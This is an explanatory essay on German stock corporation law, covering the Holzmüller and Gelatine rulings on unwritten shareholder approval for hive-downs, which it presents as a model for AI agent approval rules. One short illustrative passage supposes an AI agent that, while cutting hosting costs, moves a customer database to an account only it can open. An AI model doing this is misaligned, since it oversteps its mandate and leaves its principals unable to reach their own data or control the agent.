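# Implied shareholder approval for unlisted fundamental decisions under German corporate law, and what it offers as a model for AI agents

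## Who decides what in a German stock corporation

The shareholders of a German stock corporation (Aktiengesellschaft, AG), the company form for larger and listed businesses, vote on a limited list of matters, and the management board decides the rest. In its 1982 Holzmüller ruling, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that the board must also get shareholder approval for certain fundamental decisions that no statute lists. This unwritten approval duty is a possible model for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Those who deploy such agents also have to settle which decisions the agents may take alone.

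### The three bodies

The *Stock Corporation Act* (1965) divides power among three bodies. The management board (Vorstand) runs the company and signs for it. The supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints the members of the management board for up to five years at a time and monitors them. The shareholders act through the general meeting (Hauptversammlung), which elects the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board. In larger companies, employees also have seats on the supervisory board.

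Under section 76(1), the management board manages the company "on its own responsibility", so neither the general meeting nor the supervisory board can give it instructions, as lawyers at the firm POELLATH explain in Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). A shareholder with 60 per cent of the votes cannot use them to order the board to close a factory. Shareholders can influence the board indirectly by passing a vote of no confidence. This normally gives the supervisory board a ground for dismissing a management board member, but the supervisory board still decides whether to do so.

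German law chose this independence for the stock corporation but not for its other main company form, the limited liability company (GmbH). FAU's *Investor Ownership (Teil 1/2)* (2026), a lecture at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, notes that GmbH shareholders can take over any management question and instruct the managing director on it. Shareholders of a stock corporation have no such power, so a great deal depends on what their list contains.

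The supervisory board cannot manage the company, but some types of transaction need its consent. Under section 111(4), either the company's constitution or the supervisory board itself must specify which ones. If the supervisory board refuses consent, the management board can take the matter to the general meeting, which can override the refusal with three-quarters of the votes cast.

### The shareholders' list

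Section 119(1) gives the general meeting the decisions that the law or the articles (Satzung, the company's constitution) expressly assign to it, and names nine of them. Five come round regularly:

- the election of supervisory board members
- the use of the year's distributable profit
- the pay system and pay report of listed companies
- the formal approval of the two boards' conduct, known as discharge
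- the choice of auditor

Three more concern the company's basic structure: changes to the articles, increases and reductions of capital, and dissolution. The ninth is the appointment of special auditors to examine how the founders set up the company or how the board has managed it.

Shareholders mostly cannot use the articles to give themselves more powers. Section 23(5) allows the articles to depart from the Act only where the Act expressly permits it, and to add to the Act only where its rules are not exhaustive. In FAU's examples, a clause letting the general meeting elect the management board would be void, because the Act assigns that choice to the supervisory board, but a clause letting the meeting decide whether to set up an advisory council would be valid.

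Under section 119(2), the general meeting may decide questions of management only if the management board asks it to. Shareholders with 5 per cent of the capital can force the board to call a meeting, but they cannot make that meeting decide a management question.

A board might ask the general meeting to decide because, under section 93(4), the company has no claim against board members for an action based on a lawful resolution of the meeting. Approval by the supervisory board does not give this protection. Otherwise, board members who breach their duties are each liable to the company for the whole loss, and in a dispute they must prove that they took proper care. In a listed company, the claims last ten years.

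The protection has limits. Creditors who cannot get their money from the company may still pursue its claim against the board members despite the shareholders' vote. Unless the breach is on a list of specific breaches, they can do this only if the board members grossly failed in their duty of care. The board also gives up some freedom by asking for a vote, since section 83(2) obliges it to carry out what the meeting validly resolves. It must call the meeting at least 30 days ahead, and for a company in the DAX 40, the main German share index, the meeting can cost more than €10 million, according to FAU. FAU adds that companies avoid extra meetings where they can.

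### Fundamental decisions and the three-quarters majority

Ordinary resolutions need a simple majority of the votes cast. Decisions that change what the company is, or what its shareholders own, need a larger majority. Section 119(1) lists some of these decisions, and others appear elsewhere in the Act or in a separate statute.

Section 179 governs changes to the articles. The articles must state the purpose of the business, so a board that wants to move a brewery into property development first needs a shareholder vote on a new purpose clause.

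Under section 179a, a contract that commits the company to transfer all its assets needs a shareholder vote even if the purpose clause doesn't change. The company must make the contract available to shareholders from the day it calls the meeting, and the board must explain it at the meeting. Older rulings cite this rule as section 361, its former number.

Section 293 covers agreements between companies, most importantly the control agreement, by which a company places its management under the direction of another enterprise. Once the agreement is in force, the controlling enterprise can give the board instructions, which it could not do merely by holding a majority of the votes. Mergers, divisions and changes of legal form also need the general meeting's consent, under the Transformation Act (Umwandlungsgesetz).

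All these decisions require a simple majority of votes and at least three-quarters of the share capital represented at the vote (Nolden, Ott and colleagues, 2025, *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*). If holders of 60 per cent of the company's share capital attend and all of them vote, holders of 45 per cent of the total can pass the resolution and holders of more than 15 per cent can block it. The articles may raise or lower the three-quarters threshold for most changes to the articles, but they may only raise it for a change of purpose or a transfer of all the company's assets.

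The official English translation of the Act reflects the law of February 2023. The German text, *Aktiengesetz (AktG)* (1965), as amended to February 2026, has the same rules in sections 93(4), 119(1) and (2), 179 and 179a. But the Act now permits shares with multiple votes, which the translation still shows as forbidden. A founder with such shares cannot meet the three-quarters requirement through extra votes alone, because it is measured by capital.

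### What outsiders can rely on

If a supervisory board requires its consent for any land sale above €5 million and the management board sells a site for €9 million without it, the sale is still valid. Under section 82(1), nobody can restrict the management board's power to represent the company, so the buyer can rely on the board's signature without checking the company's internal rules. But section 82(2) obliges board members, in their relationship with the company, to respect the limits that the articles, the supervisory board and the general meeting have validly set. The members who sold the site may therefore owe damages and may lose their posts.

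Lawyers say such a rule has internal effect. If the board breaches it, the board is answerable within the company, but the transaction with outsiders remains valid. This protects trade, and the company bears the risk that its board disobeys. The weakness for shareholders is that damages do not bring back a business the board has transferred.

The listed fundamental decisions are the exception. According to FAU, a transfer of all the company's assets, a control agreement or a merger is invalid, even towards outsiders, without the shareholders' vote. A buyer who signs for everything the company owns has no binding contract until the general meeting agrees. This is hard to reconcile with section 82. *Die eigentlich uneigentliche Fusion als grundlagenrelevante Maßnahme der Geschäftsführung*, a monograph on such sales, describes section 179a as a restriction alien to a system of unlimited representation,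 and the Federal Court of Justice refused in 2019 to extend it to the GmbH (headnotes in FPS's *Urteilsanmerkung zu BGH, Urteil vom 08.01.2019*).

### How shareholders lose votes without a vote

Birke AG, an invented company, owns a bicycle factory, which earns €8 million a year, and a small rental business, which earns €2 million. Its articles already allow it to run its businesses through subsidiaries. The management board sets up a new company, Birke Rad AG, and transfers the factory to it in return for all of the new company's shares. Transferring a business to a company's own subsidiary in this way is called a hive-down (Ausgliederung).

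If the board uses the division procedure in the Transformation Act, the shareholders vote. But the board can instead move the machines, leases and patents one by one under ordinary contracts, and then nothing on the list clearly applies. The articles and the capital do not change. Birke AG still has its rental business, so it has not obviously transferred all its assets. Nobody is poorer on the day of the transfer, because Birke AG holds shares worth as much as the factory.

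The hive-down did, however, change who votes on fundamental decisions of the company that owns the factory. Before it, that company was Birke AG, and Birke's shareholders voted on its articles, share issues, mergers, use of profit and any sale of all its assets. Now the factory belongs to Birke Rad AG. The Act provides for the same votes there, but the only shareholder is Birke AG, which is represented by its management board under section 78(1). The board therefore casts every vote at the subsidiary's general meeting.

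Three later decisions show what the shareholders have lost:

- **A sale.** Birke Rad AG agrees to sell everything it owns, which is the factory. Section 179a requires a vote of the subsidiary's shareholders, and the board of Birke AG supplies it.
- **An investor.** Birke Rad AG issues new shares, and an outsider ends up with 40 per cent. From then on, €3.2 million of the factory's yearly €8 million belongs economically to the outsider. The investor pays for the shares, and the price may be fair, but Birke's shareholders have no say in it. Nor can they claim a portion of the new shares for themselves, because the right of first refusal that section 186 gives existing shareholders belongs to Birke AG, and the board can vote to exclude it.
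- **Profits.** Birke's shareholders still decide what happens to the distributable profit of Birke AG. If the subsidiary keeps its earnings, that profit is smaller, and the vote covers less.

When a business moves into a subsidiary, the parent's shareholders lose influence over it because the parent's management board casts the votes there. German lawyers call this mediatisation. The shareholders keep all their rights in the parent, but the parent now makes fewer important decisions. The supervisory board may have to consent to some of these steps if they are among its reserved transactions. Its consent is no substitute for a vote by the shareholders, and section 93(4) shows that the Act does not treat it as one.

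### Closed lists and catch-all standards

The board of Birke AG has bypassed the shareholders without making any decision that the statute lists as theirs. Section 119(1) and the provisions that supplement it form a closed list, meaning that the named decisions need approval and all others are left to the agent, which here is the board. The principal, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, is strictly the company, but the shareholders take that role in these votes.

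With a closed list, a board can usually tell before it signs whether it needs a vote, so it does not have to spend a month and a large sum on a meeting just to be safe. But the list names legal forms, such as a merger or a change to the articles, and a board can often reach much the same result through a form that is not listed. Parliament can add that form only once someone has thought of it or used it.

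Some of the named items are also less clear than they look. According to *Die Veräußerung des ganzen Gesellschaftsvermögens gemäß § 179a Abs. 1 AktG*, a monograph on that provision, courts and scholars have not managed to define when a company transfers its "entire" assets. A numerical threshold can make an item clearer. Section 111b, for example, requires the supervisory board's consent when a listed company makes a deal with a related party worth more than 1.5 per cent of its assets, subject to exceptions. But a threshold only clarifies an item already on the list and doesn't help with other kinds of transaction.

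The alternative is a catch-all clause that requires shareholder approval for any decision of a described gravity, even if no one listed it beforehand. The Act already has milder general clauses. Under section 90(1) the management board must report to the chair of the supervisory board on "other important events", and under section 121(1) the company must hold a general meeting whenever its interests require one. Neither clause gives shareholders a vote on management. This may be partly because mistakes are more serious under a catch-all approval rule. A board that reports a trivial event wastes a little of the chair's time, whereas a board that misjudges whether a decision needs approval either calls an expensive meeting unnecessarily or breaches its duty.

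Approval rules for AI agents can have the same gap. Suppose a firm requires its agent to ask before it deletes data, spends more than €500 or writes to customers. The firm tells the agent to cut hosting costs, and the agent moves the customer database to a cheaper provider, under an account that only the agent can open. None of the rules required it to ask first, but the firm can now reach its data only through the agent.

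## Holzmüller, 1982: the harbour business moved without a vote

In 1972 the management board of a German timber company moved the company's port into a subsidiary without asking the general meeting, much as the board of Birke AG did with its bicycle factory. A shareholder sued in 1975 and lost in both Hamburg courts, but on 25 February 1982 the Federal Court of Justice granted part of the claim. The published judgment, which Haufe reproduces, omits the company's name, but Löbbe identifies it in *Corporate Groups* (2004) as J.F. Müller & Sohn AG.

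### The timber company and its port

The company arranged, carried out and financed timber deals and ran a facility for handling and storing timber and other goods. In 1967 it obtained full handling rights for its port. The port then grew into a separate operation that depended little on the timber trade.

The company's articles originally let it take stakes only in businesses in timber and similar trades. On 14 July 1972 the general meeting adopted a wider clause that let the company found, buy and invest in other businesses, and hand its own operations over to them "wholly or in part". A board member told the meeting that the change was meant to turn the company into a holding company, which would exchange the port's assets for a block of shares in a new company. A merchant, R, who held 250,000 of the 3.2 million marks of share capital, or just under 8 per cent, voted for the clause.

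A new GmbH already existed by 22 June, three weeks before the vote. On 13 November this GmbH, the timber company and three other founders set up a partnership limited by shares (KGaA). A KGaA issues shares like a stock corporation, but a general partner with unlimited liability manages it; here that was the GmbH. The timber company contributed the whole port, debts included, at book value and received 95,997 shares of 50 marks each, almost all of the KGaA's capital of 4.8 million marks. The timber company later owned all the shares and all of the GmbH. The judgment shortens the KGaA's name to Holzmüller KGaA, and lawyers know the case by that name.

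The board never asked the general meeting to vote on the transfer itself. According to R, the port was the company's main business, and the remaining timber trade contributed little to its assets or earnings. He suspected the board wanted to raise new capital through the port business so that it could exclude the minority shareholders, who would have had a right of first refusal on new shares in the parent. The company replied that timber was its traditional core business and was struggling only because the construction market was weak. It said the two businesses had grown apart and it planned no capital increase.

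R asked the courts to declare the transfer void. If they refused, he wanted the company to take the port back. Failing that, he wanted a declaration that the parent's shareholders had to approve the subsidiary's major decisions, especially capital increases. He died before the case ended, and his executors carried it on.

### Why the whole-assets rule did not apply

R's best hope of undoing the transfer was the rule that a transfer of all a company's assets does not bind the company without a shareholder vote (now section 179a). But the timber company had kept its timber business, so the court had to decide how much a company can transfer before the rule applies.

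The Hamburg appeal court had compared the replacement value of the transferred assets with that of the assets the company kept. The Federal Court found this inconclusive because it ignored debts and expected earnings. It looked instead at the purpose of the rule, which is to stop a company from giving up the basis of its business against its shareholders' will. The rule therefore applies to the transfer of a live business unless the company can still pursue the aims in its articles itself with what it has kept, even on a smaller scale.

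The timber company could still carry on its business after the transfer. Its timber trade was a separate business that it meant to continue, and was profitable at least until the end of 1972. Profits later fell sharply and may have turned into losses, but the court considered only the position at the date of the transfer. The court also counted the company's stake in a foreign-trade subsidiary, since such holdings had long been part of the business.

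A legal scholar, Timm, had proposed in 1980 that courts apply the rule by analogy when a company transfers its main business to a subsidiary but keeps something else. The court refused. Parliament had written "whole" in the Stock Corporation Act, while the competition statute of the time used "wholly or to a substantial part", so the narrower wording looked deliberate. The court also called the resulting uncertainty intolerable, because nobody could say exactly where a "substantial" part begins, and under this rule a wrong guess leaves the other party without a contract.

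### Why permission in the articles was not enough

R's second argument was that the board had changed the company's purpose in practice without a formal vote. The court found no such breach, and said that one would not have invalidated the transfer with respect to outsiders anyway. The 1972 clause allowed the company to hand over its operations "wholly or in part", which the court read to include transferring assets to a subsidiary. It did not limit "hand over" to contracts under which another company runs the business for a time, because such contracts were fairly rare and the clause also dealt with founding and buying companies.

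No statute required a vote, and the articles permitted the transaction. In the court's view, this showed only that the board did not need to change the articles again. The court still had to decide whether the board could use that permission for a decision of this size without asking the shareholders.

The court accepted that everyone at the July meeting must have understood the purpose of the new clause, but held that this could not replace the general meeting's consent to the hive-down itself. It did not explain at length why the July vote fell short, but the sequence of events suggests a reason. The clause covered any part of the business, at any time and on any terms. The shareholders had heard an outline of the plan for the port but had not voted on the terms. The founders set up the subsidiary only four months later, with articles that allowed it to issue new shares to outsiders.

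R's vote for the clause therefore did not stop him from objecting to how the board used it. But the court later counted what he had learned at the meeting against him when it considered how long he had waited to sue.

### Could the board reasonably assume that it might decide alone?

The court based the duty to ask shareholders on section 119(2), under which the board may put a management question to the general meeting. Boards normally do this voluntarily, to protect themselves from liability, but the court held that in exceptional cases they must do it.

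The court held that some fundamental decisions affect shareholders' membership rights, and the financial interest in their shares, so deeply that the board cannot reasonably assume it may take them on its own responsibility. This applies even when the board's powers and the wording of the articles formally cover the decision. A board that fails to ask the shareholders in such a case breaches its duty of care.

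Three facts about the port met this test:

- The transfer concerned the core of the company's activity.
- The port was the company's most valuable branch.
- The transfer changed the structure of the business from the ground up.

The court contrasted this with founding or buying a subsidiary and giving it the capital it needs, which a board can ordinarily do alone.

Later in the judgment, the court explained that the transfer had deprived the general meeting of its direct influence on the port's capital and profits, because the parent's board now exercised every shareholder right in the subsidiary. Lawyers call this loss of influence mediatisation.

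Under the court's wording, a decision therefore does not require a vote merely because a large sum of money is at stake. If the board had closed the port because it was losing money, shareholders might have been hurt badly, but the company's remaining assets would still have been subject to their votes. Löbbe reports that most writers in the following years similarly thought that a new strategy or a large speculative deal did not require a vote, because they understood the ruling to protect existing shareholder rights and not to create new ones.

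The test is partly circular, because what a board may reasonably assume about its powers depends on what those powers are. The board had little to guide it in 1972. Löbbe describes Holzmüller as the first decision at the highest level to recognise unwritten powers of the general meeting. The court relied on scholars who wanted to give a parent's shareholders a say in its subsidiaries, but the works it cited on that point date from 1974 onwards. The court still found a breach. The test makes more sense if it requires the board to consider the effects of its decision. A board that had considered how the move affected the shareholders' votes would have had good reason to doubt that it could decide alone, even without a precedent.

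### A valid transfer and a late lawsuit

Although the board had breached its duty, the transfer remained valid, because the duty to ask had only internal effect.

A serious objection to this was that section 82(1) protects outsiders who rely on the board's signature, while the other party here was a company that the timber company itself controlled. The appeal court had suggested that the protection should not apply in such a case, or where the other party could see that the board was abusing its power. The Federal Court disagreed on the facts. The promise to contribute the port was part of the contract that founded the new company. Once that company existed, with its registered capital, the promise affected the public as well as the parent. The law also forbids a company to return contributions to its shareholders unless it reduces its capital or dissolves. So the parent could not reclaim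 the port just because its board had exceeded its authority.

The court was more generous about who could sue. Every shareholder is entitled to have the company respect their membership rights, and a board that bypasses the general meeting infringes those rights. A single shareholder can therefore sue the company to stop the measure or have it reversed. The company had objected that R had no right to bring these claims, and some scholars doubted that a lone shareholder should be able to interfere in management. The court replied that R was defending the general meeting's part in the decision. It saw no danger that one shareholder would override the majority, because the company could defeat the claim at any time by obtaining the meeting's approval afterwards.

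R's claim for the return of the port failed because he had waited too long. A shareholder who wants to challenge a resolution of the general meeting has one month. The court did not apply that deadline directly to a case without a resolution, but it held that the delay must not be out of proportion to it. The dates were against R:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1972 | The board announces the plan at the general meeting |
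| November and December 1972 | The subsidiary is founded and registered |
| January 1973 | A circular tells shareholders that the transfer is complete and hints at a later capital increase |
| After January 1973 | R negotiates with the company to secure his right to new shares, without success |
| June 1975 | R files his lawsuit, two and a half years after the transfer |

The court thought the company, as sole owner, could have dissolved the subsidiary and taken the port back without insurmountable difficulty. But by 1975 the new structure had been running for years, and dismantling it would have taken a good deal of money and effort. The port had also done especially well since the move, and the timber company's shareholders had benefited through its distributions. The court concluded that R had far exceeded a reasonable period. It did not say how long a reasonable period was, and the question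 is back before the Federal Court on appeal in a recent case from Cologne.

R's negotiations with the company did not help him. A shareholder who first tries to settle may lose the chance to reverse the transaction while the talks continue.

### The gap in the statute

The executors' remaining requests concerned the future. In considering these, the court found that the Stock Corporation Act did little for the shareholders of a parent company. Most of the Act's rules on corporate groups protected the outside shareholders of the controlled company. Before the 1970s, Löbbe notes, courts and writers had also concentrated on parents that drained their subsidiaries. To protect a parent's shareholders, section 293(2) does give them a vote when their company enters into a control agreement. But a parent that controls its subsidiary simply by owning it needs no such agreement, so its shareholders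 do not get that vote.

The court called this a gap. If it left the gap open, a board could too easily avoid the shareholders' statutory votes by first moving the business into a subsidiary. The appeal court had preferred to wait for legislation or further academic work, but the Federal Court thought this left judges too little room to develop the law. It added that such moves hurt minority shareholders much more than the majority, which can put pressure on a board by refusing it discharge or passing a vote of no confidence.

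The court confined its ruling to the case before it, in which the board had moved by far the more valuable part of the business into a wholly owned subsidiary founded for that purpose. It did not adopt the general rule some scholars wanted, under which the parent's shareholders would take part in every important decision of a subsidiary.

For the same reason, the court rejected the request for a vote by the parent's shareholders on everything that needed a three-quarters majority in the subsidiary. Some of those decisions, such as a change of name or registered office, hardly affect the parent's shareholders. Others usually do, and the court gave as examples agreements with other companies, a further transfer of all the assets and the dissolution of the subsidiary. It did not rule on these individually.

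### Why new shares in the subsidiary needed the parent's shareholders

The executors did win on capital increases. The court declared that the parent had to obtain its own general meeting's approval before the subsidiary increased its capital. Approval required the same majority as a capital increase in the parent itself.

The company argued that it was not planning a capital increase. But it had also told the courts that separating the port would make it easier to find outside investors if the port ever needed more equity. The subsidiary's articles had authorised the general partner to issue 2.4 million marks of new capital, with the supervisory board's consent, and to exclude existing shareholders from buying it. They also allowed the new shares to carry a different share of the profits, which the court considered especially dangerous. The authorisation had expired in November 1977, but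 the parent's board could renew it at any time. If R's side waited for an actual increase, a lawsuit might again come too late.

If outsiders had bought all 2.4 million marks of the subsidiary's new capital, they would have held a third of its enlarged capital of 7.2 million, and R's indirect stake in the port would have fallen from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. He would also have lost money if the outsiders had paid less than their shares were worth. Suppose the port was worth 24 million marks and the outsiders paid only the face value of 2.4 million. The subsidiary would then be worth 26.4 million, and their third would be worth 8.8 million. The parent's holding would have lost 6.4 million marks in value, and R's portion of that loss would have been about 500,000.

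The right of first refusal could not protect R against this loss, because after the hive-down it belonged to the timber company, whose board could decide not to use it. The court's order gave the decision back to the shareholders, whose stake was at risk. They could allow the increase and either let their company buy the new shares or exclude it and take them up themselves. If they agreed to neither, for instance because the subsidiary wanted to acquire a property in return for shares, their resolution needed a special objective justification. This condition also helps a shareholder as small as R, who could not have blocked a three-quarters majority alone.

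The court required a vote even if the parent intended to buy every new share, leaving none for outsiders. The parent would still be moving more of its money out of its shareholders' direct reach, and the shareholders would miss the chance to invest in the port themselves. The board might also change its mind about buying the shares, or sell them later. Timm had wanted to exempt this case, and so apparently had Lutter, another scholar whose work the court used.

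This duty also has only internal effect, so the new shares would still be valid if the board ignored it. A shareholder therefore has to act before the increase takes place. The court left open whether the duty would have existed if the general meeting had approved the hive-down, before or afterwards, with the majority needed to change the articles. Overall, the executors won on one point and had to pay two-thirds of the costs.

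### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

Many accounts state that the port made up 80 per cent of the company, but they disagree about what the figure measures. Löbbe puts it at about 80 per cent of the assets, as does Quimbee's *Holzmüller*, a case summary for American law students. *Bedarf der Vorstand einer AG zum Erwerb eines Unternehmens der Zustimmung der Hauptversammlung?* (Böffel, 2016) puts the share at 75 to 80 per cent of the assets, citing a legal commentary. But *Holzmüller Doctrine in International Corporations (Part I)* (Schulz and Pikulska, 2025) gives about 80 per cent of total sales.

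The Federal Court's judgment contains neither version. The text that Haufe reproduces describes the port as the "most valuable" branch, and by far the more valuable part of the business in assets and earnings, but gives no percentage. In *Gesellschaftsrechts-Geschichten*, a collection of studies on the background of leading company-law cases, Fleischer and Thiessen (2018) trace the exact figures to the Hamburg appeal court's 1980 decision.

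The figure more likely refers to assets, because the appeal court had compared the assets on each side. The sales version may come from confusion with the recent Cologne case, the main subject of Schulz and Pikulska's article, where they put the subsidiary's share at about 80 per cent of group sales. If the figure does rest on the appeal court's comparison, it comes from a method that the Federal Court found inadequate, at least for deciding whether a company had transferred all its assets.

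Whether a business is measured by its assets or its sales can decide a case. A port might account for 80 per cent of a company's assets but only half its sales. In 2004 the Federal Court held that other transactions must reach roughly the scale of Holzmüller before shareholders get a vote, so lawyers have had to work out a threshold from a judgment that contains no number.

### The first critics

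The first reactions were mostly hostile. Sünner wrote in 1983 of a feared revolution, according to Böffel, and Götz complained in 1984 of legal uncertainty. Also in 1984, Heinsius called the result a "desert of legal uncertainty", as quoted by Löbbe. A board now had to judge whether a decision was "fundamental" and what it could "reasonably assume", with only one example in the judgment for comparison.

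Heinsius and Martens also accused the court of making law that only parliament could make, by giving the general meeting a power that neither the Act nor the articles contained. The court's reliance on section 119(2) made the ruling easier to attack. Critics pointed out that the provision serves to protect the board from liability and gives shareholders no right to be asked.

Many of them would have preferred to derive the duty from the statutory votes on changes to the articles and the company's structure. The duty would then have carried the three-quarters majority those votes require, whereas a vote under section 119(2) normally needs only a simple majority. The 1982 judgment did not specify a majority for the hive-down itself, and the court settled on three-quarters only in 2004. But under that approach, the vote could also have determined whether the transaction was valid towards outsiders,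 as many of the statutory votes do, and the court wanted to avoid this.

Lutter and Großfeld were among the few early defenders. The best argument on their side was that the statute left a parent company's shareholders largely unprotected, a gap the court had identified. Löbbe reports that almost all commentators accepted that this was a real problem, including many who disliked the solution. They regretted that the court had decided only the individual case instead of setting out clear principles.

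The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer than the complaint about lawmaking, because the court had used the same argument itself. It had refused to extend the whole-assets rule because the rule's limits would become unclear, and then it adopted an even vaguer standard. The two positions are compatible only because a breach of the new duty leaves the transaction valid. The buyer therefore doesn't have to work out whether the seller's shareholders should have voted, but the members of the seller's management board do, and they may be personally liable to the company for the loss if they get it wrong.

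According to Löbbe, to avoid later lawsuits, boards made it customary to ask the general meeting whenever there was the slightest doubt, even where a vote did not seem objectively necessary.

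## Gelatine, 2004: the duty confined to rare cases

Boards that asked their shareholders whenever they were in doubt had to wait 22 years after Holzmüller for better guidance. On 26 April 2004, the second civil panel of the Federal Court of Justice, which had also decided Holzmüller, ruled on two lawsuits against the same gelatine manufacturer (II ZR 155/02 and II ZR 154/02). Lawyers call the largely identical judgments Gelatine I and Gelatine II. The panel kept the unwritten duty to seek shareholder approval but confined it to transactions on roughly the scale of the 1982 case.

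### Twenty-two years without a number

Everyone agreed that a board could move a small workshop into a subsidiary without a vote. The 1982 judgment did not say how large a business had to be before that changed, so legal writers proposed thresholds of their own. Löbbe collects the main ones:

| Writer | When the shareholders should vote |
|---|---|
| Habersack | From 10 per cent of the balance-sheet assets or of the group's total value |
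| Lutter | From 15 per cent of the assets |
| Liebscher | From 25 per cent of revenue or of the company's total value |
| Wollburg and Gehling | From 50 per cent of the assets |
| Wahlers, Veil | From 50 per cent of the nominal share capital |
| Reichert | From 50 per cent of the assets, if the business also belongs to the company's core |
| Wiedemann | When the company's profile or the structure of its strategic units changes |
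| Hüffer | Only in blatant cases, close to a transfer of all the assets |

Hüffer later gave a figure of 75 per cent of the assets, as Lampe (2007) notes in *The Role of the General Meeting in the Two-Tier-System*, a seminar paper from the University of Hamburg.

A business with 20 per cent of the assets and 30 per cent of the revenue would have needed a vote according to Habersack, Lutter and Liebscher, but not according to Wollburg and Gehling. The writers agreed only that the duty did not apply below 10 per cent of assets, revenue or profit.

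They also disagreed about which kinds of transaction counted. Some included every hive-down and comparable steps inside a subsidiary, and others wanted votes on large purchases and sales too. Löbbe cites ten lower-court decisions from the 1990s, on matters as different as a transfer of land to a subsidiary and the merger of a subsidiary, and finds that they followed Holzmüller without answering the open questions. Austria's Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1996.

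Each precautionary vote that a board called in response gave opponents a resolution to challenge in court. According to Löbbe, "professional shareholders" often brought abusive lawsuits against these resolutions. A lawsuit could hold up the transaction, and if it was urgent, the shareholder could put great pressure on the company to pay for a settlement.

Ulmer's 2005 editorial in the law journal ZHR, *Vom Umgang mit rechtsfortbildenden BGH-Urteilen*, put much of the blame on the legal profession, which he said had made an elephant out of a gnat. The court had understandably left the limits of its 1982 ruling open. Scholars responded with "anticipatory obedience" and extended the ruling well beyond its facts. Lawyers extended it further in practice because they have to recommend the safest course to protect their clients and themselves from liability.

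Ulmer saw the same thing happening to a November 2003 ruling on long-term loans from a GmbH to its shareholders. Almost every commentator applied it to cash pooling, the routine netting of bank balances within a corporate group. According to the panel's presiding judge, the court had not meant to address or even hint at cash pooling.

Another ZHR editorial, Henze's *Wirtschaftsbelange der Kapitalgesellschaften versus Minderheits- und Gläubigerschutz* (2005), was more critical of the court. Henze agreed that the mass of contradictory opinions had made the purpose of Holzmüller unrecognisable, but thought the judges should have cut the doctrine back earlier, in the Altana/Milupa case, which had grown out of the uncertainty. His criticism seems fair, because although the lawyers had exaggerated the duty, a lawyer who advised a board to go ahead with a hive-down of 40 per cent of the business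 had no ruling to rely on.

### Two subsidiaries move down a level

Both cases concerned Deutsche Gelatine-Fabriken Stoess AG (DGF), which made and sold gelatine itself and through subsidiaries. It wholly owned three of these: Gelita, a German GmbH; Extraco, a Swedish company; and DGF Stoess Holdings, an English company.

In 1998 DGF's management board transferred the shares in the Swedish and English companies to Gelita, which increased its capital as part of the deal. DGF still owned everything, but it now held these two companies through Gelita. The board did not ask the general meeting first. A shareholder objected that this was illegal, and in 2000 the board asked the meeting to approve the restructuring.

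Shareholders cast 905,519 votes. The claimant cast 270,805 against and other small shareholders about 1,000, which left the board with just under 70 per cent. A three-quarters majority would have required about 679,000 votes, some 45,000 more than the board received. The claimant's side had an objection citing Holzmüller recorded in the minutes, and sued.

Gelatine II concerned a plan that the board had not yet carried out. DGF held 49 per cent of a limited partnership whose general partner was a GmbH, and the board wanted to move this holding into a wholly owned subsidiary for tax reasons. This time the board asked the shareholders for approval first. Holders of 66.4 per cent of the capital represented at the meeting approved the plan, and holders of 30.02 per cent, including the claimants, opposed it. Here too, the claimants argued that the resolution had failed.

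### Why the claimants wanted three quarters

The board had asked the shareholders in both cases, so the dispute was about the majority required. DGF's articles required only a simple majority unless the articles or a mandatory legal rule required more. By that standard, the board had won both votes comfortably. With nearly 30 per cent of the votes cast, the claimant could block a resolution only if it needed a three-quarters majority. The claimants therefore had to find a mandatory rule that applied to these transfers.

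Under section 179(2), which governs changes to the articles, the transfers would have required a majority of three quarters of the capital represented if they had changed the company's constitution in substance. The court found that they had not. DGF's articles allowed it to found and buy other companies, take stakes in them and bring them under common management. Under them, DGF was expected to work partly through subsidiaries, and the management board could decide whether to hold a particular stake directly or one level further down.

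The other possible source of a three-quarters requirement was the unwritten approval duty. The court agreed with the claimants that this duty requires a three-quarters majority, but they still lost because it held that neither transfer was large enough to trigger the duty. The board had therefore asked for approval it did not need, and the simple majorities it obtained were sufficient.

### The kind test

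The court held that unwritten powers of the general meeting exist "only exceptionally and in narrow limits" (quoted in Böffel). It also rejected broad readings of Holzmüller, such as Lutter's, which treated the parent's general meeting as the basic decision-making body of the whole group. The court said it had never meant to write internal rules for corporate groups. Any extra influence the duty gives shareholders over how a group develops is only a side effect of protecting them in exceptional cases.

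The duty can arise only when the board's action affects the shareholders' membership rights and financial interests so strongly that it comes close to requiring a change to the articles, even though it is formally within the board's powers and the wording of the articles. Shareholders need protection in these cases because they lose influence when an important business moves into a subsidiary, and because a fundamental decision by the board can permanently reduce the value of their shares.

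The Gelatine test is easier to apply than the 1982 formula, which depended on what the board could reasonably assume about its own powers. A board can now compare the effects of its plan with decisions that the statute reserves for shareholders. But the comparison is imprecise, because a hive-down does not change the text of the articles and the board has to judge how closely a shift in voting power resembles an amendment.

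The court applied the kind test generously. In Holzmüller the parent had moved its own business into a subsidiary, whereas DGF moved companies that were already subsidiaries. Before 1998 DGF's management board voted the Swedish company's shares. Afterwards Gelita's managing directors, whom DGF's board appointed, voted them. This put DGF's shareholders one step further from decisions about the Swedish company's management and profits. The court counted this as mediatisation and took the same view of the plan to move the 49 per cent holding.

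But the loss was smaller than in Holzmüller. DGF's shareholders had no direct vote in the Swedish company before the transfer, and because Gelita was a GmbH, DGF's board could still instruct Gelita's managing directors. If even this extra layer satisfies the kind test, the test excludes few transfers from a parent to its subsidiary. It does exclude transfers between subsidiaries on the same level, where Löbbe sees no mediatisation because the transferred company stays at the same distance from the parent's shareholders.

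The law and accounting firm Rödl & Partner agrees about sideways moves in *Unwritten general meeting responsibilities of German stock corporations in the M&A context* (2024). But it writes that a measure always has a mediatisation effect if it affects 70 to 80 per cent of the company's total assets. This confuses the kind of measure with its size. DGF's transfers had the effect although they were small, and a sideways move lacks it even if it involves nearly the whole group.

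### The size test

A measure of the right kind must also be large enough. The judges rejected all the thresholds in the literature, from 10 to 50 per cent, as too low to justify an exception to the statutory division of powers. They held that the business affected must be about as important to the company as the harbour was in Holzmüller.

In Gelatine I the judges compared the transferred business with the group by total assets, nominal equity capital, revenue and pre-tax profit. The business made up at most 30 per cent of the group on any of these measures, which they called "far below" the threshold. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Gelatine*, the Swedish company provided 30 per cent of DGF's revenue and the English company had no effect on its finances.

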